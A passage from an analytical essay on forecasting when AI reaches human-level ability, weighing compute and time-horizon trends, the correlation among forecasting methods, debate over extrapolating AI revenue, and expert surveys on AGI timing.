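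AI systems have reportedly already reached that one-week horizon, ahead of even the simple trend. This is also hard to explain with the model. At Crox's figure of 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute, the model's measured relationship between compute and horizons gives a doubling time of 7.7 months. That is close to METR's long-run trend and less than half as fast as the recent one. The published estimates don't suggest that compute growth doubled after 2024. Either those estimates leave out much of what reasoning models gained from new kinds of training, or horizons are less closely tied to compute than the model assumes.

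A slowdown would still matter. The next table shows when the horizon would reach a working year under the proportional rule, starting from 40 hours in September 2026.

| Doubling time at first | Compute growth continues | Halves from January 2028 | Halves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | May 2028 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| 207 days | November 2029 | September 2031 | January 2033 |

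If the recent pace is real, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect this milestone much. It would matter far more for forecasts with later endpoints, such as Cotra's upper anchors or Erdil's $20 trillion.

The spending required is one reason to expect growth in training compute to slow eventually. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, then 3.6-fold yearly growth in training compute requires spending on the largest run to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Nvidia's revenue, a rough measure of what the world spends on AI chips, only doubled in the past year. The largest runs can outgrow the industry for a while by using a bigger share of its chips, but that share can't exceed 100%. Whitfill and colleagues cite a second reason from an Epoch AI article by Edelman and Ho, who expect lengthening lead times to slow compute growth.

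Kwa and colleagues also expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, though extra investment in algorithms would partly offset this. They thought AI would begin to automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out one possible result, a runaway in which AI improves AI without more compute, because in their equations a shortage of researchers never holds up progress. AI 2027, by contrast, assumes that research labour matters greatly. The trend over time can't show which assumption is right, because compute and the number of researchers have been growing together.

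### Whether the trends confirm one another

Compute, benchmark and horizon forecasts mostly give dates before 2040, and agreement among several methods naturally makes people more confident. Sarma and colleagues reason this way about a wider set of methods that includes expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models. They describe these approaches as independent, so they treat the shared shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal, but they warn that all the methods have serious limitations.

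How much agreement adds depends on whether the methods would go wrong together. If *n* forecasts are equally good and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as having

***n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)**

independent forecasts. Three forecasts with unrelated errors are worth three. At a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.5, and at 0.8 barely more than one. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI trends, but there are reasons to think it is high. Compute is a main cause of both benchmark scores and time horizons, and Epoch AI and METR test many of the same models. If compute stopped growing, all three lines would probably bend within a year or two of each other.

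*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of Moore's and Wright's laws across many hindcasts for other technologies. In the vast majority of cases, both laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them was almost no evidence that either forecast was accurate.

Agreement between measurements protects against faults that affect only one of them. If METR had badly misjudged how long its tasks take people, the Epoch Capabilities Index would not share the error, yet the two imply similar doubling times. A commenter on an essay by Stefan Schubert, described below, pointed to other groups that had found horizons doubling about every four months with different tasks and different people. So the recent rise in measured ability is probably real, but as evidence about whether it will last, these measurements together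 are little better than a single one. Revenue is somewhat more independent, because customers can refuse to pay for a model that scores well, but it also depends on better models and more chips.

### The burden of proof

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that caution about evidence no longer favours long timelines. People he calls epistemically conservative distrust hunches and long chains of argument and want clear empirical trends. He writes that they once had good reason to dismiss human-level AI within a few decades as speculation, since even Cotra's model depended on a doubtful comparison with the brain. Extrapolating METR's time horizons requires fewer contestable assumptions, he argues, and extrapolating AI revenue requires fewer still. Plausible revenue extrapolations make AI a large share of the economy within a decade. Very long timelines require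 revenue growth to slow dramatically, and Schubert puts the "burden of proof" on whoever predicts this. He accepts that technical obstacles or political intervention could break the trend.

Yarrow Bouchard, the most persistent critic in the discussion that followed, answered that the revenue is equally compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow products that sell well and never lead to human-level AI. Bouchard's deeper objection is that extending a trend without a causal account of why it should continue is "mysticism" rather than empiricism. Extending a car's acceleration far enough would predict that it passes the speed of light, but nobody does this because everyone knows what limits a car. Bouchard also gives the example of share prices, where an investor can't simply project the last three years' rise over the next three.

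A trend without an explanation is some evidence, provided that trends of its kind have tended to last, so the objection is too strong if taken literally. Farmer and Lafond made their forecasts from past costs alone. They deliberately left out why solar panels or polystyrene were getting cheaper, and the size of their errors was still predictable. The examples of cars and share prices involve kinds of trends that tend not to last, because a car has a known top speed and buyers have already bid up the shares of any company whose growth they can foresee.

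The question is then which reference class AI revenue belongs to, and Bouchard has a better case there. Another commenter quoted figures from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies. Once their revenue passed $50 million, their growth rates tended to fall by a third to a half with each doubling. Erdil's 30 percent is close to the low end of that range. If Nvidia's next doubling takes a year, as the last one did, Nvidia would reach the $20 trillion threshold in late 2042 with a slowdown of a third per doubling, or in the late 2060s with a slowdown of a half. Steady percentage growth would be unusual for a company, even though it looks like the cautious assumption because it adds nothing to the data.

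Schubert's conclusion holds up fairly well even if growth slows. With a slowdown of a third per doubling, Nvidia's revenue would still reach about $10 trillion in ten years, or 8 percent of last year's world output. With a slowdown of a half, it would reach about $5 trillion. Either would make AI a large part of the economy. The same commenter noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had so far kept growing much faster than the ICONIQ pattern would imply. But Bouchard is right that revenue could become very large without human-level AI, and Schubert offers no trend for progress to that level.

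The cause of the capability trends doesn't clearly favour either side. Compute and algorithms drive them, which is a reason to expect progress to continue for as long as companies can afford more chips and to slow afterwards. The further a forecast departs from the record, the stronger the argument it needs. Someone who predicts that growth will stop next year has to name a cause, and so does someone who predicts that it will hold its present rate through five more doublings.

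### Asking experts for a date

A direct survey of experts is a rival outside view, since relying on it means deferring to other people's judgement and requires no model of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent large survey, with answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

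The headline date leaves out the other 20 percent. Multiplying the figures gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, and 50 percent only around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. The definition is also strict, requiring the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone could accept every trend in the table above and still expect the last few occupations to take decades.

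The panel's answers on METR's horizons are easier to check. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also gave even odds of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached 8 hours, if the usual ratio between the two horizons holds. The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile, because they imply that the horizon would roughly double in eight months and then take three years or more to slightly more than double again.

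AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated nearly all the questions from its 2016 and 2022 surveys. It drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues, as Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast in the 2016 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

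The forecast hardly moved for six years and then jumped by 13 years in one, so it was probably not tracking progress closely during those six years. The answers to the two questions also remain 69 years apart, the kind of conflict Hanson had pointed out. Differences this large suggest that many respondents answered without much thought.

Wording can also mislead the people who report the results. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about three scenarios for 2030. It revised its account of the answers after the critic titotal and others showed that the question's framing did not support the original reading, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows. Wording also matters for the 2050 date, which is a forecast of when a panel will agree that AGI exists. Experts may go on disagreeing for years after a system meets the definition.

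Forecasts also depend on who makes them. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that reviewed expert forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, thinks people who forecast AI on Metaculus are unusually interested in it, which could make their dates too early. It also reports that 33 superforecasters asked in 2022, before ChatGPT, gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048. The 2026 panel's superforecasters imply about 40 percent by 2047, under a different definition. Schubert also questions the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's economists, who expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050 even if AI outperforms top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. He suspects they had not thought much about what such AI would do to an economy.

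Surveys are also less of an alternative to trend extrapolation than they seem. Respondents have seen the same graphs and may be partly extrapolating from them informally, with a discount for whatever each person thinks the graphs leave out. In 2016, the median respondent's own date matched the one implied by the fractional-progress answers.

Measured trends deserve more weight than the panel on the pace of progress over the next few years, because the panel's expectations were too low on the one quantity that can already be checked. Farmer and Lafond give a precedent: for decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three. The surveys deserve more weight on the endpoint. METR's horizon covers only tasks that someone can score, and Nvidia's revenue rises with any product that uses its chips, whereas the panel had to consider every office job, including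 those for which nobody has built a test. That is a good reason to keep a substantial probability on dates after 2040, but a weaker reason to treat 2050 as the middle of the range. People who saw three years of expected progress happen within months would probably have given an earlier date if asked again.
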